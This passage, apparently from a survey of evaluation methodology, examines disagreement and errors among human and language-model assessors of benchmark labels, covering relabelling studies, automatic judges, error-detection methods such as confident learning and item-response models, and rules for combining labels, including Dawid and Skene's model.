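*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* summarises the experiment as showing that conservative assessors left the ranking of systems stable, while liberal ones disrupted it. The rarity of relevant documents helps explain the difference. In a pool of 1,000 documents of which 82 are relevant, about the same proportion as in TREC-4, a conservative assessor who misses half of the relevant documents still labels the other 41 correctly. A liberal assessor who finds all 82 but also accepts a tenth of the other documents adds 92 wrong ones, so most of the documents labelled relevant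 are not. If the liberal assessor accepts any document that contains the words of the query, systems that match keywords will gain an advantage on every topic.

This is compatible with Voorhees's result. The TREC assessors were trained, and their differences largely reflected how they understood particular topics. The experiment also mixed assessors at random from topic to topic, so one person's bias could rarely affect a whole set of judgments. Carterette and Soboroff simulated persistent biases, and each topic had few judgments to offset a mistake. Voorhees's finding therefore supports using one careful assessor per topic, but it gives little reason to trust a large group of hurried workers who all take the same shortcut.

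Demeester and colleagues cite work by Bailey and others in which using assessors with different knowledge of the task and subject significantly changed comparisons between search engines. In a TREC task on finding documents for lawsuits, where people had helped to produce the results, correcting the assessors' errors also greatly changed relative scores. A general bound on these changes would need assumptions about how the labels go wrong.

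### Relabelling a modern collection

Voorhees's topics had long narratives, and the documents were news articles of about 550 words. Modern collections often have neither long narratives nor long documents. In the TREC Deep Learning 2019 passage collection, which researchers have used heavily to develop neural search systems, each topic is a short web query without any explanation, and the passages average about 30 words. Parry and colleagues had this collection relabelled to see whether the older finding still holds.

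Eight academics who work on search took part, with two judging each of the 43 topics. They received every passage that the original assessors had labelled at least "related" to the query, and a sample of those labelled not relevant. They saw the original definitions of the four grades but not the original labels, and they could look up unfamiliar subjects with a search engine the researchers provided.

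Parry and colleagues found poor agreement, reporting an overlap of 0.15 on the four-grade scale, compared with the 0.36 they list for Voorhees. Most of this apparent fall is misleading, because when they reduced the four grades to two, overlap with the original assessors was between 0.45 and 0.48, similar to the older figures. The 0.15 may also not be an overlap. In their table, the four overlap values behind it (0.12, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.19) are identical to the values of Cohen's kappa for the same groups. The two measures are very unlikely to match four times, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

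A kappa of about 0.15 is still very low. The assessors had trouble telling adjacent grades apart, and some marked passages down for being incomplete. A passage that referred to goldfish only as "they" could answer the query "do goldfish grow" for a reader who knew what "they" meant, but not for one who saw the passage alone. In nine cases, a passage's grade changed from not relevant to perfectly relevant.

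Assessors sometimes agreed on the purpose of a search but still graded passages differently. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both assessors thought the searcher wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to Paris, and both required it for the top grades. They differed over passages that gave only a general location or covered fares, and kappa on this topic was 0.08.

Parry and colleagues then tested whether assessors would agree more if they were given a narrative, a fixed written description of the information need. They chose three queries, with low, medium and high agreement, and two narratives for each. Half of the assessors judged the passages using one narrative and half using the other. Agreement was higher on the medium-agreement query than on the low-agreement query, by 24 per cent in one group and 46 per cent in the other. The researchers conclude that a fixed narrative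 reduces ambiguity, but that the wording of the query remains the greatest cause of disagreement.

The second conclusion fits these numbers better than the first. The percentages compare different queries, each with a narrative. Measuring what a narrative adds would require comparing the same query with and without it. Three queries are also too few to generalise from.

Even so, the ranking of systems again changed little. The average tau between the original ranking and those from mixed sets of judgments was 0.897. These sets used the original assessor's judgments for about a third of the topics, which makes agreement with the original ranking more likely. With only the new assessors, tau was 0.879, so about 6 per cent of system pairs changed order.

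### A human score of 0.81

Parry and colleagues also used the new judgments to score people as if they were search engines. They sorted the passages for each query by the average grade from its two new assessors, then scored this order against the original labels. It achieved an nDCG@10 of 0.81, well short of a perfect 1, although the assessors had read every passage. The best automatic systems, which used large language models or smaller models trained on their output, had reached 0.78 to 0.80.

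The researchers treat 0.81 as a reasonable upper bound, and suspect that a system with a higher score would have learned the original assessors' preferences rather than become better at search. They knew of no system that had exceeded it. The bound is approximate, with a margin of about 0.05 either way, and it depends on how the two people's grades are combined. Taking the lower grade gives 0.76, and taking the higher one gives 0.79. An average over more people might predict the original labels better. The assessors also had an easier task than the systems, since they sorted a prepared selection instead of searching 8.8 million passages.

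Within that margin, the collection can't show that a system scoring 0.80 is better than one scoring 0.78, or that either is worse than a person. It can still distinguish both systems from much weaker ones.

Some of the strongest systems also ranked lower under the new labels. GPT-4o fell significantly when it reordered results from BM25, a traditional keyword method, but its rank changed less when a neural system supplied the results. A group of models that compare several passages at once generally fell too, while traditional keyword systems mostly kept their ranks.

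Overfitting is one possible explanation, because developers have spent years choosing designs and training methods that do well on this collection, and newer models often learn from older ones that did well on it. But RankZephyr, a smaller language model trained to imitate larger ones, often did better with the new labels, which overfitting alone doesn't explain. Parry and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was sensitive to the order of the passages it received, a bias that RankZephyr's training was meant to reduce.

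### Why a high tau says little about the winner

Kendall's tau gives every pair of systems the same weight, so a comparison between the best and worst systems counts as much as one between the top two, even though it is much easier to get right. With 40 systems there are 780 pairs, of which only 45 are within the top ten. If a new assessor's judgments reversed the order of the top ten and left the rest of the ranking unchanged, tau would still be 1 − 90/780, or about 0.88.

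The modern rankings were not that bad, and a measure that gives more weight to the top positions was also about 0.9. But the strongest systems are often so close that a small change in the labels can reorder them, and these comparisons matter most for claiming a new best result. A tau of 0.9 supports the claim that neural systems beat keyword search on this collection, but it is almost no evidence that a system with a lead of 0.01 is better.

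### Relevant sentences in a privacy policy

Relevance judgments can also serve as classification labels, where an assessor decides whether a sentence belongs to the answer. Ravichander, Black and colleagues built such a dataset, PrivacyQA, in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019). Crowd workers looked at the app store pages of 35 mobile apps and wrote 1,750 questions about privacy, without seeing the policies. Seven experts with legal training then picked the sentences in the policy that were relevant to each question, or decided that the policy did not answer it. At least three experts answered each of the 400 test questions.

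The experts agreed on 74 of 100 sampled questions. This count was generous, since two sets of sentences agreed if they shared any text, and a single dissenting expert didn't count as a disagreement. The disagreements on the other 26 questions had several causes.

| Reason for disagreement | Questions |
|---|---|
| Different readings of what the user was asking | 11 |
| Different evidence for whether a practice takes place | 4 |
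| Different readings of the policy | 3 |
| Only a partial answer in the policy | 2 |
| Other legitimate differences, including personal views | 6 |

Experts disagreed more often because the question was ambiguous than because the policy was. "Who can contact me through the app" could be about the app's features, the company's own use of contact details, or other companies' use of them. The law students who labelled OPP-115 also had trouble separating first parties from third parties, but here the problem arises before anyone has read the policy. An expert who guesses wrongly what the user meant will pick the wrong sentences, however well they understand the law.

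Ravichander and colleagues scored each expert's selection against the other experts' and obtained an F1 of 68.9 per cent. The best model they tested, based on BERT, reached 39.8, and a system that called every question unanswerable would have scored 28. BERT is now very old, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the comparison method is sound because people and models are scored on the same scale. The experts' F1 was lowest for questions about third parties, at 61 per cent.

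Stable rankings are less reassuring in this setting. Differences in interpretation may average out when a researcher compares ten systems over 400 questions, but a person who asks one question about one app gets one answer, and its quality depends on how the system interpreted the question.

### Automatic judges at TREC 2025

Because human judgments are expensive, organisers increasingly ask whether language models can supply them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a track that made this a separate task. Its topics were requests of two or three sentences, such as one about how sport affects society, athletes' pay and business. The organisers used a language model to help divide each request into smaller parts, and people checked the result. Each passage received a grade from 0 to 4, based mostly on how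 many of these parts it covered.

The best automatic judgments agreed with the human ones at a rate of 0.30 to 0.34, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that automatic judging remains difficult. The rate seems to be the share of pairs of passages that the model and the human put in the same order, in which case every tie lowers it. It probably isn't the share of passages that received the same grade, because the organisers describe counting pairwise agreements, ties and disagreements, and they give the rate even for submissions that didn't use the 0–4 scale.

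Cohen's kappa is easier to interpret. The highest value was 0.21, for an open-weight OpenAI model that also had the highest agreement rate, 0.34. Two other submissions had an agreement rate of 0.32 but a kappa of about zero. A kappa of 0.21 is low, but the new human assessors of the 2019 collection had kappas between 0.19 and 0.27 with each other on a four-grade scale. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and Upadhyay and colleagues don't report how well a second human would have done on theirs, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the disagreement is due to model error.

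The organisers also ranked 46 retrieval submissions using labels from a group of language models. The overall order was again close to that from human labels, and the same two submissions came first and second. However, the submission that ranked fourth with human labels ranked eighth with the models' labels.

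## Mistakes by assessors and how they are found

When a model and a human assessor grade the same passage differently, as they often did at TREC 2025, the human may be wrong. Someone has to look at the item again to find out. Large benchmarks have too many items for people to recheck them all, so researchers use automatic methods to choose which labels people should check.

### Kinds of mistake

A slip is a momentary lapse by someone who could have given the right answer, so asking the same person again may reveal it. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an assessor marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another. Mistakes due to a lack of expertise are more stable, and only a better-informed person can find them. In another example, an assessor with medical knowledge twice accepts the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the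 risk of fractures, while an assessor without that knowledge rejects it both times.

An assessor who misreads a guideline repeats the same mistake on one type of item. GoEmotions assessors were supposed to choose "neutral" whenever they weren't certain of an emotion. Anyone who took the word to mean "without emotion" would have mislabelled the unclear comments and got the rest right. Omissions are categories that apply but that the assessor left out.

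Benchmarks can inherit errors from older benchmarks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that later benchmarks had copied faulty solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and wrong answer keys from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. Some of these errors had spread to many variants of the same question. Copying can also leave a correct label without support. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) describe a tax question in LegalBench whose answer follows from the full statute but not from the excerpt given to the model, which lacks the tax rates.

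Chew and colleagues checked whether mistakes were concentrated in long or complicated texts. In VariErr, the dataset of sentence pairs with explained labels, neither sentence length nor the number of shared words predicted which labels would differ from the consensus.

### Why omissions dominate

Suppose a scheme has 43 categories and two of them apply to each image. If an assessor decided on each category separately and got 1 per cent of the decisions wrong, the average image would have 0.41 wrongly added labels and 0.02 missing ones. Wrong additions would be about 20 times as common as omissions, because 41 categories could be added by mistake and only two could be missed.

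People faced with a long list of categories tick what they notice and move on, so most boxes stay blank without a decision. An assessor can omit a category simply because it never came to mind, but has to think of a category and accept it to add a wrong one. The longer the list, the harder it is to keep all of it in mind. The OPP-115 researchers allowed for this when they kept data practices that only one of three law students had recorded.

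A team can make assessors decide on every category by asking about each one separately. An assessor can then miss a category only by wrongly answering "no", which is less likely than omitting it but still possible. This method is also expensive, because a million images and 43 categories would need 43 million answers, even with one assessor per image.

### Fires and bicycle accidents in Incidents1M

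Incidents1M contains more than a million images of disasters and accidents in 43 categories. Crowd workers labelled them by answering yes-or-no questions about particular incidents. In *Theia* (July 2026), Giano, Severini and colleagues had two vision-language models describe 100,000 of the images. Another model, which did not see the images, judged whether each description mentioned a given incident. The researchers compared its answers with 173,179 of the original labels and inspected some of the mismatches by hand.

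Two nearly identical pictures of small, contained outdoor fires had different labels. One was labelled as "on fire" and the other was not, though nothing visible explains the difference. Two pictures of obvious bicycle accidents lacked the bicycle accident label. The models had described both accidents correctly, but the scoring counted these descriptions as false positives.

The bicycle labels are plain errors. The fire labels are less clearly wrong, because "on fire" doesn't specify whether a campfire counts. Each fire label is defensible on its own, but no single rule would justify both.

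Giano and colleagues inspected only mismatches, so their conclusion that the measured scores are a lower bound on how well the models describe images doesn't follow. If a worker and a model both missed an accident, the mistake counted in the model's favour and nobody checked it. The paper also gives examples of wrong labels rather than an error rate. Wrong labels can explain only some of the mismatches. The descriptions mentioned an earthquake for fewer than 5 per cent of the images labelled with one, probably because a picture of rubble doesn't show why a building fell.

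### Confident learning

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for errors in ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. Their method, confident learning, uses an ordinary classifier to estimate which categories assessors confuse and how often.

The classifier first gives every test item a probability for each category. It must not have learned from that item's label, or it might repeat the label. The researchers therefore either used a model trained on other data or split the test set into parts and scored each part with a model trained on the rest.

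The method then builds a table with a row for each given label and a column for each probable true label. An image labelled "tiger" counts as a probable cheetah if its cheetah probability is at least as high as the average for images labelled "cheetah". The method scales the entries to sum to 1, so the diagonal entries add up to the share of items whose labels seem right. If that share is 0.95 in a set of 10,000 images, the estimated number of errors is 500.

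Those 500 are the items with the lowest margins. An item's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The table is based on the assumption that the chance of an error depends only on the true category. Under this assumption, tigers can be mistaken for cheetahs more often than for CD players, but a blurred image of a tiger is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

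Five crowd workers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest test sets, where workers checked only a sample. Each worker chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. By this rule, an average of 51 per cent of the checked items had label errors, ranging from 15 per cent for handwritten digits to 90 per cent for sound clips. This gives an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent across the ten test sets.

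| Test set | Checked | Counted as errors | Majority for the model's label | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 1,047 | 10.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 275 | 54 | 18 | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 10 | 0.15% |

The counting rule includes many items that are ambiguous rather than mislabelled. IMDB reviews are labelled either positive or negative, but on 552 of the 725 supposed errors neither label received a majority of workers' votes. Across the nine test sets with a breakdown, workers agreed on the model's label for 48 per cent of the supposed errors and reached no majority on 34 per cent. For the rest, they agreed that both labels applied or that neither did.

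Confident learning also misses many errors. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending about 67 seconds on each, against 5 for the crowd workers. They found problems with 41 per cent of the flagged images and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones. Since about 89 per cent of images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the true error rate is closer to 20 per cent than 6. By these figures, confident learning found only about a quarter of the errors.

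The most common problem among the unflagged images was a missing second label, which affected 9.1 per cent of them. Only 3.2 per cent needed their original label replaced. A classifier that recognises the labelled object gives it a high probability, so the image has a large margin even if the labels omit another object. ImageNet allows only one label per image, so the labelling scheme caused these omissions, not the assessors.

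Removing the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. The researchers then scored the models on only the 1,428 images with a clear correction. On these images, the large model NASNet ranked first against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. ResNet-18 would also overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the full test set if the share of images with a clear correction rose from about 3 to 9 per cent.

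Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the assessors' habitual mistakes, or that developers have tuned newer designs to the flawed test labels. The way they selected the images may also explain part of the reversal. The corrected labels came from a ResNet-50's predictions, so for each of these images people chose a ResNet-50's prediction over the original assessor's label. This gives similar models an advantage, and ResNet-50 itself came second. A fairer comparison would use errors that people had found without a model.

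### Item-response models

Educational testers have long used item-response theory to find bad exam questions. If the best students get a question wrong more often than the weakest do, the answer key may be at fault. Land and Bikel applied this idea to 114 AI models and seven benchmarks with almost 21,000 items. The probability that model m matches the reference label of item i is

P(yᵢₘ = 1) = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

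where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. θₘ is the model's ability, estimated from all the benchmarks together. The item has four parameters. Its difficulty bᵢ is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two limits, and aᵢ is how steeply the curve changes there. The lower limit cᵢ is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, typically by guessing, and the upper limit dᵢ is the chance that an extremely able model does.

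The upper limit dᵢ is close to 1 for a sound item. Suppose a question has two options, so that c = 0.5, with a = 5 and b = 0. If dᵢ = 1, a model of ability −1 matches the label about 50 per cent of the time and a model of ability 1 more than 99 per cent of the time. If dᵢ = 0, the weaker model still matches it about half the time, but the stronger one does so less than 1 per cent of the time. When dᵢ is low, greater ability doesn't help a model match the label. The label may be wrong, the item may have no single best answer, or the question may be too hard for even the best models.

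The estimates of d cluster at 0 and 1, so they are poorly suited to ranking suspicious items. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compare how closely the two curves match the models' answers. They rank an item higher the better the d = 0 curve fits relative to the d = 1 curve. The d = 0 curve fit better for 874 items. One of the flagged items is a question about business etiquette in Japan, where the answer labelled as better in the benchmark claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

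GPT-5.4 judged 95 per cent of the labels on the top 200 items to be wrong, not counting items it classed as subjective. It made these judgements after reading other strong models' arguments for and against the labels. Taking GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged, but this doesn't rule out an error that many strong models share. Precision is 81 per cent over all 874 items when the subjective ones count as successes. Land and Bikel give no figure that counts them as false alarms.

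A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, did nearly as well, with 91.5 per cent precision in the top 200. Most of the information therefore comes from strong models' disagreement, and the curve adds a little. The method also needs a large panel. Precision in the top 100 was 98 per cent with all the models, 90 per cent with 29 and 71 per cent with seven.

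Many of the labels it caught did not come from an individual assessor. Some came from a program that checked the format of an answer, or from an older model acting as judge. In one benchmark, the builders inserted factual errors into good answers and labelled the altered versions as worse. In some pairs, they had also forced the correct answer to be very short, so a reader could reasonably prefer the longer one despite its errors.

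### Audits by language models

A language model can also examine labels directly, and experts can then review the doubtful cases. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, did this for MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the values from the notes and scripts had calculated the scores, so people had not made these labels by hand.

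The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each label five times, along with the record of how it had been derived. They flagged the label if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful problem, which gave 279 flagged items out of 1,047, or 26.6 per cent. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, a script had counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions made no sense for the patient, such as a correction for high blood sugar applied to someone whose blood sugar was low.

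Gemini then recalculated every score from the notes alone, without seeing the old label. At least four of five runs usually had to agree for the new label to count. For 27.3 per cent of all items, the new label either differed from the old one by more than 5 per cent or stated that the score couldn't be calculated. Ye and colleagues treat the similarity of the two percentages as a sanity check, though a rather weak one, since the same model produced both.

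Three physicians provided better evidence by recalculating scores for 50 items on which the old and new labels differed most. One physician reviewed each item, mostly without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the old one in 10. These were the most disputed items, so the result doesn't measure how often the old labels are right in general. It does show that some of the flagged labels were wrong, and that Gemini's replacement was also wrong in about a quarter of these cases, if the physician was right.

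*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audits the human judgments in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations with two possible replies, one of which a person has marked as better. The researchers measured the probability a language model gave each recorded choice, then measured it again after showing the model a similar conversation with its label. They repeated the second step for 15 similar conversations and flagged records whose average change was unusually large or small compared with their neighbours'. This flagged 450 of the 8,552 records in the test data.

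Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged record with the neighbour that conflicted with it most. It found 191 errors. At least two of three models from different companies confirmed 118 of these, and all three confirmed 38. The count depends heavily on how many models must agree. Song and colleagues report that the models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong.

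Gemini marked flagged records as mistaken in 31.5 per cent of cases and randomly chosen records in 18.4 per cent. The flags clearly help, but the rate for random records is surprisingly high. Either nearly a fifth of the human choices in HH-RLHF are mistakes or Gemini labels some legitimate preferences as mistakes. No new human assessors checked the records, so we can't tell which.

In the largest recent audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent based on Claude to inspect more than 34,000 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major problem in 25.7 per cent of the tasks. That figure is not a rate of label error, because the problems include vague instructions and missing software as well as wrong answers.

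The researchers compared the agent's findings with problems that people had found independently. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agent found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had already proposed to fix, and 14 of its 24 findings matched one of them. On two science benchmarks, 50 and 41 per cent of its findings matched lists made for testing auditors. Such lists are incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings are also correct. When the researchers checked 11 findings outside the maintainers' list, about eight were right.

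### Flags on hard, ambiguous and minority-view items

All these methods look for labels that a model rates as unlikely or that differ from the model's own answer. Wrong labels often fit this description, but so do correct labels on hard questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with deliberately tempting wrong answers, and each question was accepted only after two other experts had answered it correctly. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of its 165 questions. Weaker models had answered these more or less at random, while stronger ones had chosen the same tempting answer. The researchers assumed that the labels were right. Some of the six could still be wrong, but the models' answers alone can't show whether they are.

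Methods for detecting label errors raise more false alarms on ambiguous items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured this with VariErr, which had 878 labels, counting each different label once per item. The assessors had rejected 129 of their own labels on a second look. Each detection method ranked all 878 from most to least suspicious.

| Method | Rejected labels in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 15 |
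| Best method based on a classifier's training record | 24 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Votes of the four assessors | 42 |
| GPT-4, after reading the assessors' explanations | 46 |
| The other assessors' verdicts on the explanations | 47 |

GPT-4 is now very old, and current models would probably do better. The more lasting result is that at least 43 of the 54 labels it wrongly placed in its top 100 were valid labels for items with more than one valid label. GPT-4 was good at finding items on which people differ, but much worse at telling which of their labels were mistakes. The assessors had the same weakness when they judged one another's explanations.

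These methods cannot distinguish a mistake from a sincere minority view. In Song and colleagues' study, a model trained on the HH-RLHF choices agreed with 41 per cent of the supposedly wrong ones and about 71 per cent of a clean sample. They take this as evidence that the supposedly wrong records are genuine contradictions. But a preference for blunt replies would also be hard to learn if most people in the dataset preferred gentle ones. Deleting such records makes the data more consistent by removing the labels of people who disagree with the majority. The risk is greatest for labels such as toxicity, where the minority may be the group that a comment insults.

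Checking whether identical inputs have the same label doesn't require trusting a model. Xiao and Cai did this for PolicyGuardBench, in which a system decides whether a series of actions violates a written policy. They found 279 groups of records with identical text but conflicting labels. In one version of the test set, any system that always gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with at least 61 labels. The conflicts don't show which labels are wrong, and the summaries of the actions may have left out a detail that distinguished the cases. The check also can't find errors in items that appear only once.

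Careful reading can also flag correct labels as errors. Xiao and Cai considered reversing a label in ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, but decided on review that the original was right. A flag therefore justifies reviewing an item but not changing its label. When a model and a person disagree, deciding which is right requires evidence about the item itself.

### Asking assessors for reasons and a second look

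VariErr collected some of that evidence by having assessors explain their labels and later judge the explanations. Their reasons make it possible to tell a misreading from an unusual but sensible interpretation. In one item, the first sentence said that some people had made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The second said that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. One assessor labelled the pair both a contradiction and an entailment, and justified the entailment by saying that both sentences suggested "the speaker does not understand". All four assessors, including the one who wrote it, later rejected that explanation.

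Chance-corrected agreement, measured by alpha with the MASI distance, was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that the assessors who gave them still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other assessors accepted. The rise to 0.50 is more meaningful because each assessor could drop a label for their own reasons, whereas removing labels that other people reject raises agreement almost by definition.

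The published share of VariErr items with an error, 37.6 per cent, is also too high. Only 129 labels meet the researchers' definition of an error, so at most 25.8 per cent of items could contain one, even if each label belonged to a different item. The higher figure probably counts every item for which any assessor withdrew an explanation, even if another assessor still stood by the same label.

This procedure took each assessor about 26 hours in the first round and 15 in the second, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item for the group. For a large benchmark, it would be practical only for a sample or for items that a faster method had already flagged. But a team that reviews only flagged items won't learn how many errors remain among the others. Northcutt and colleagues could estimate this for ImageNet only because their experts also examined images that their method had not flagged.

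Assessors who recheck their own work mainly catch slips. Someone who lacks the necessary knowledge or has misread the guidelines will probably still find their wrong explanation convincing. Other assessors may notice the mistake, but they may also reject a reading that is merely unusual. In VariErr, either the author or the other assessors failed to accept 153 explanations for the label "neutral". In 92 of these cases, only the other assessors objected.

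## Combining several assessors' labels

Assessors may still disagree about an item's label after a second look, but most benchmarks need a single answer. The choice of rule for combining the labels can change a system's score by several points, even when the assessors' labels stay the same.

### Majority, union and unanimity

Suppose a category applies to 100 of 1,000 segments. Three assessors each find it in 80 per cent of those segments and wrongly add it to 5 per cent of the others, and their mistakes are independent. Combining the same votes in three different ways can then produce three very different answer keys.

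| Rule | True cases found | Wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Union (at least one vote) | 99 | 128 |
| Majority (at least two votes) | 90 | 7 |
| Unanimity (all three votes) | 51 | 0 |

More than half of the union's labels are wrong, because any of the three assessors can add the category by mistake to each of the other 900 segments. Requiring all three to agree adds almost no wrong labels but misses half of the true cases.

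A majority vote does best here only because of the error rates in the example. If each assessor found 40 per cent of the true cases and never added the category wrongly, a majority vote would find 35 of the 100 true cases and a union would find 78. The best argument for a union is that omissions are the most common mistake when the list of categories is long.

### Adjudication

A team can ask people to settle each dispute instead of counting votes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) documents this process in unusual detail. Two assessors independently answered three questions about each of 120 episodes of AI agents at work. Their answers to the second question matched in only 65 per cent of episodes, so they met once to clarify the criteria and then answered it again separately.

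Agreement on that question rose to 74 per cent, but Cohen's kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31. These figures imply that chance agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.63, so the assessors were now giving one answer much more often than before. They may have learned a shared default answer from the meeting more than a better way to tell the cases apart.

The assessors then resolved the remaining 80 disagreements in a second meeting. These were 22 per cent of all the decisions, and 62 of the 120 episodes have at least one reference label that depends on the discussion. The rules allowed the assessors to leave a case unresolved, but they never did. This may be because the evidence contained an answer to every dispute, or because two people in a meeting find it easier to agree than to record a failure to agree. The team kept the original labels, so others can see which ones changed.

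Assessors can also agree on a label that none of them gave at first. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, two raters discuss any pair of scores that differ by two points or more, and may settle on a third value. If one rater gave a reply 1 and the other gave it 3, a final score of 2 could mean that the reply is mediocre. But the reply could also be good on one reading of the situation and bad on another, which the final score would not show.

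### Dawid and Skene's model

Majority voting gives a careless assessor's label the same weight as a careful one's. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each assessor's error rates together with the true labels. It doesn't require an answer key because it compares each assessor's labels with everyone else's.

The model has two sets of unknowns. μ(c) is the share of items whose true label is c, and πᵣ(c, o) is the probability that assessor r reports label o when the true label is c. Neither the true labels nor the error rates are known, so the method starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority labels. It uses them to estimate each assessor's error rates, then uses those rates to calculate how likely each label is for each item, and repeats the two steps.

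The first calculation, called the E-step, gives the probability that item i has true label c, where yᵢᵣ is assessor r's label for it:

γᵢ(c) = μ(c) ∏ᵣ πᵣ(c, yᵢᵣ) / Σₖ μ(k) ∏ᵣ πᵣ(k, yᵢᵣ)

The second, the M-step, recounts the shares and error rates, using these probabilities as fractional labels. If every assessor labelled all N items,

μ(c) = Σᵢ γᵢ(c) / N

πᵣ(c, o) = Σᵢ γᵢ(c) 1[yᵢᵣ = o] / Σᵢ γᵢ(c)

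where 1[yᵢᵣ = o] is 1 if assessor r gave item i the label o, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose A, B and C decide whether a category applies to each of 100 segments.

| Who marked the category | Segments | Majority | Probability after one E-step | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and one other | 14 | yes | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 1 | yes | 0.91 | 0.97 |
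| Only A | 6 | no | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Only B or only C | 4 | no | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Nobody | 65 | no | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The category applies to 25 of the 100 segments by majority label. A marked 24 of these (0.96) and 6 of the other 75 (0.08). B and C each marked 18 of the 25 (0.72) and 2 of the 75 (0.027). For a segment that only A marked, the product is 0.25 × 0.96 × 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.0188 if the category applies and 0.75 × 0.08 × 0.973 × 0.973 = 0.0568 if it does not. The probability that the category applies is therefore 0.0188/(0.0188 + 0.0568), or 0.25.

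The M-step now counts each of these six segments as a quarter of a true case. A's estimated rate of wrongly adding the category falls from 0.08 to 0.067, and the estimated hit rate for B and C falls from 0.72 to 0.68. The next E-step raises the probability of a true case from 0.25 to 0.36. After many rounds the probability settles at 0.81, and the model estimates that B and C each miss about 40 per cent of the true cases. The model favours A's label over the two-to-one majority because it gives that label more weight than the blanks from B and C.

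### Errors that assessors share

Multiplying the assessors' probabilities is valid only if the assessors' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose a category applies to half of the segments, and two assessors each mark it in 80 per cent of the segments where it applies and 20 per cent of those where it doesn't. One vote for the category makes the odds 4 to 1 that it applies. Two independent votes make them 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But if the second assessor always copies the first, the probability is still 0.80.

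Assessors rarely copy each other, but they may make the same errors because they share a training session, a misleading guideline or a gap in their knowledge. In the example, B and C might both have learned a narrow definition of the category, while A used a broad one. Counting the blanks from both B and C would then count one opinion twice, and who is right would depend on the guidelines. This can't be detected from the votes alone. Three yes-or-no votes have eight possible patterns, and since the proportions of those patterns must sum to one, only seven can vary freely. The model also has seven parameters, and it fits the 100 segments perfectly, so the good fit is no evidence that the errors were independent.

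The model also assumes that every item has one true label. An assessor who belongs to a minority that finds certain comments insulting will appear to have a high error rate, so the model will give that person's votes less weight. Xu and Jurgens therefore call pooling a normative choice and not a purely technical one.

### Keeping the probabilities

Many users of the method keep only the most probable label for each item. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) instead use the probabilities of all the labels to score AI systems, because they want rankings that change little when some assessors are removed. A response with a 0.2 probability of being wrong, 0.3 of being partly right and 0.5 of being right earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 points.

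Their clearest success is on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers judged by 65 people, who were unanimous on only 17 per cent of them. When the researchers removed random assessors, a system's rank typically moved by 0.26 places with majority voting, 0.22 with Dawid and Skene's hard labels and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all the assessors included, every rule ranked the six chatbots, which are now very old, in the same order, although one chatbot's score rose from 0.48 to 0.62.

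The method made no difference to rankings on two datasets with higher agreement, and it did worse than majority voting on a set of 39 medical summaries with two assessors each. The result on the summaries isn't surprising, because two assessors using three grades provide only eight free proportions for fitting a model with 14 parameters, so the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

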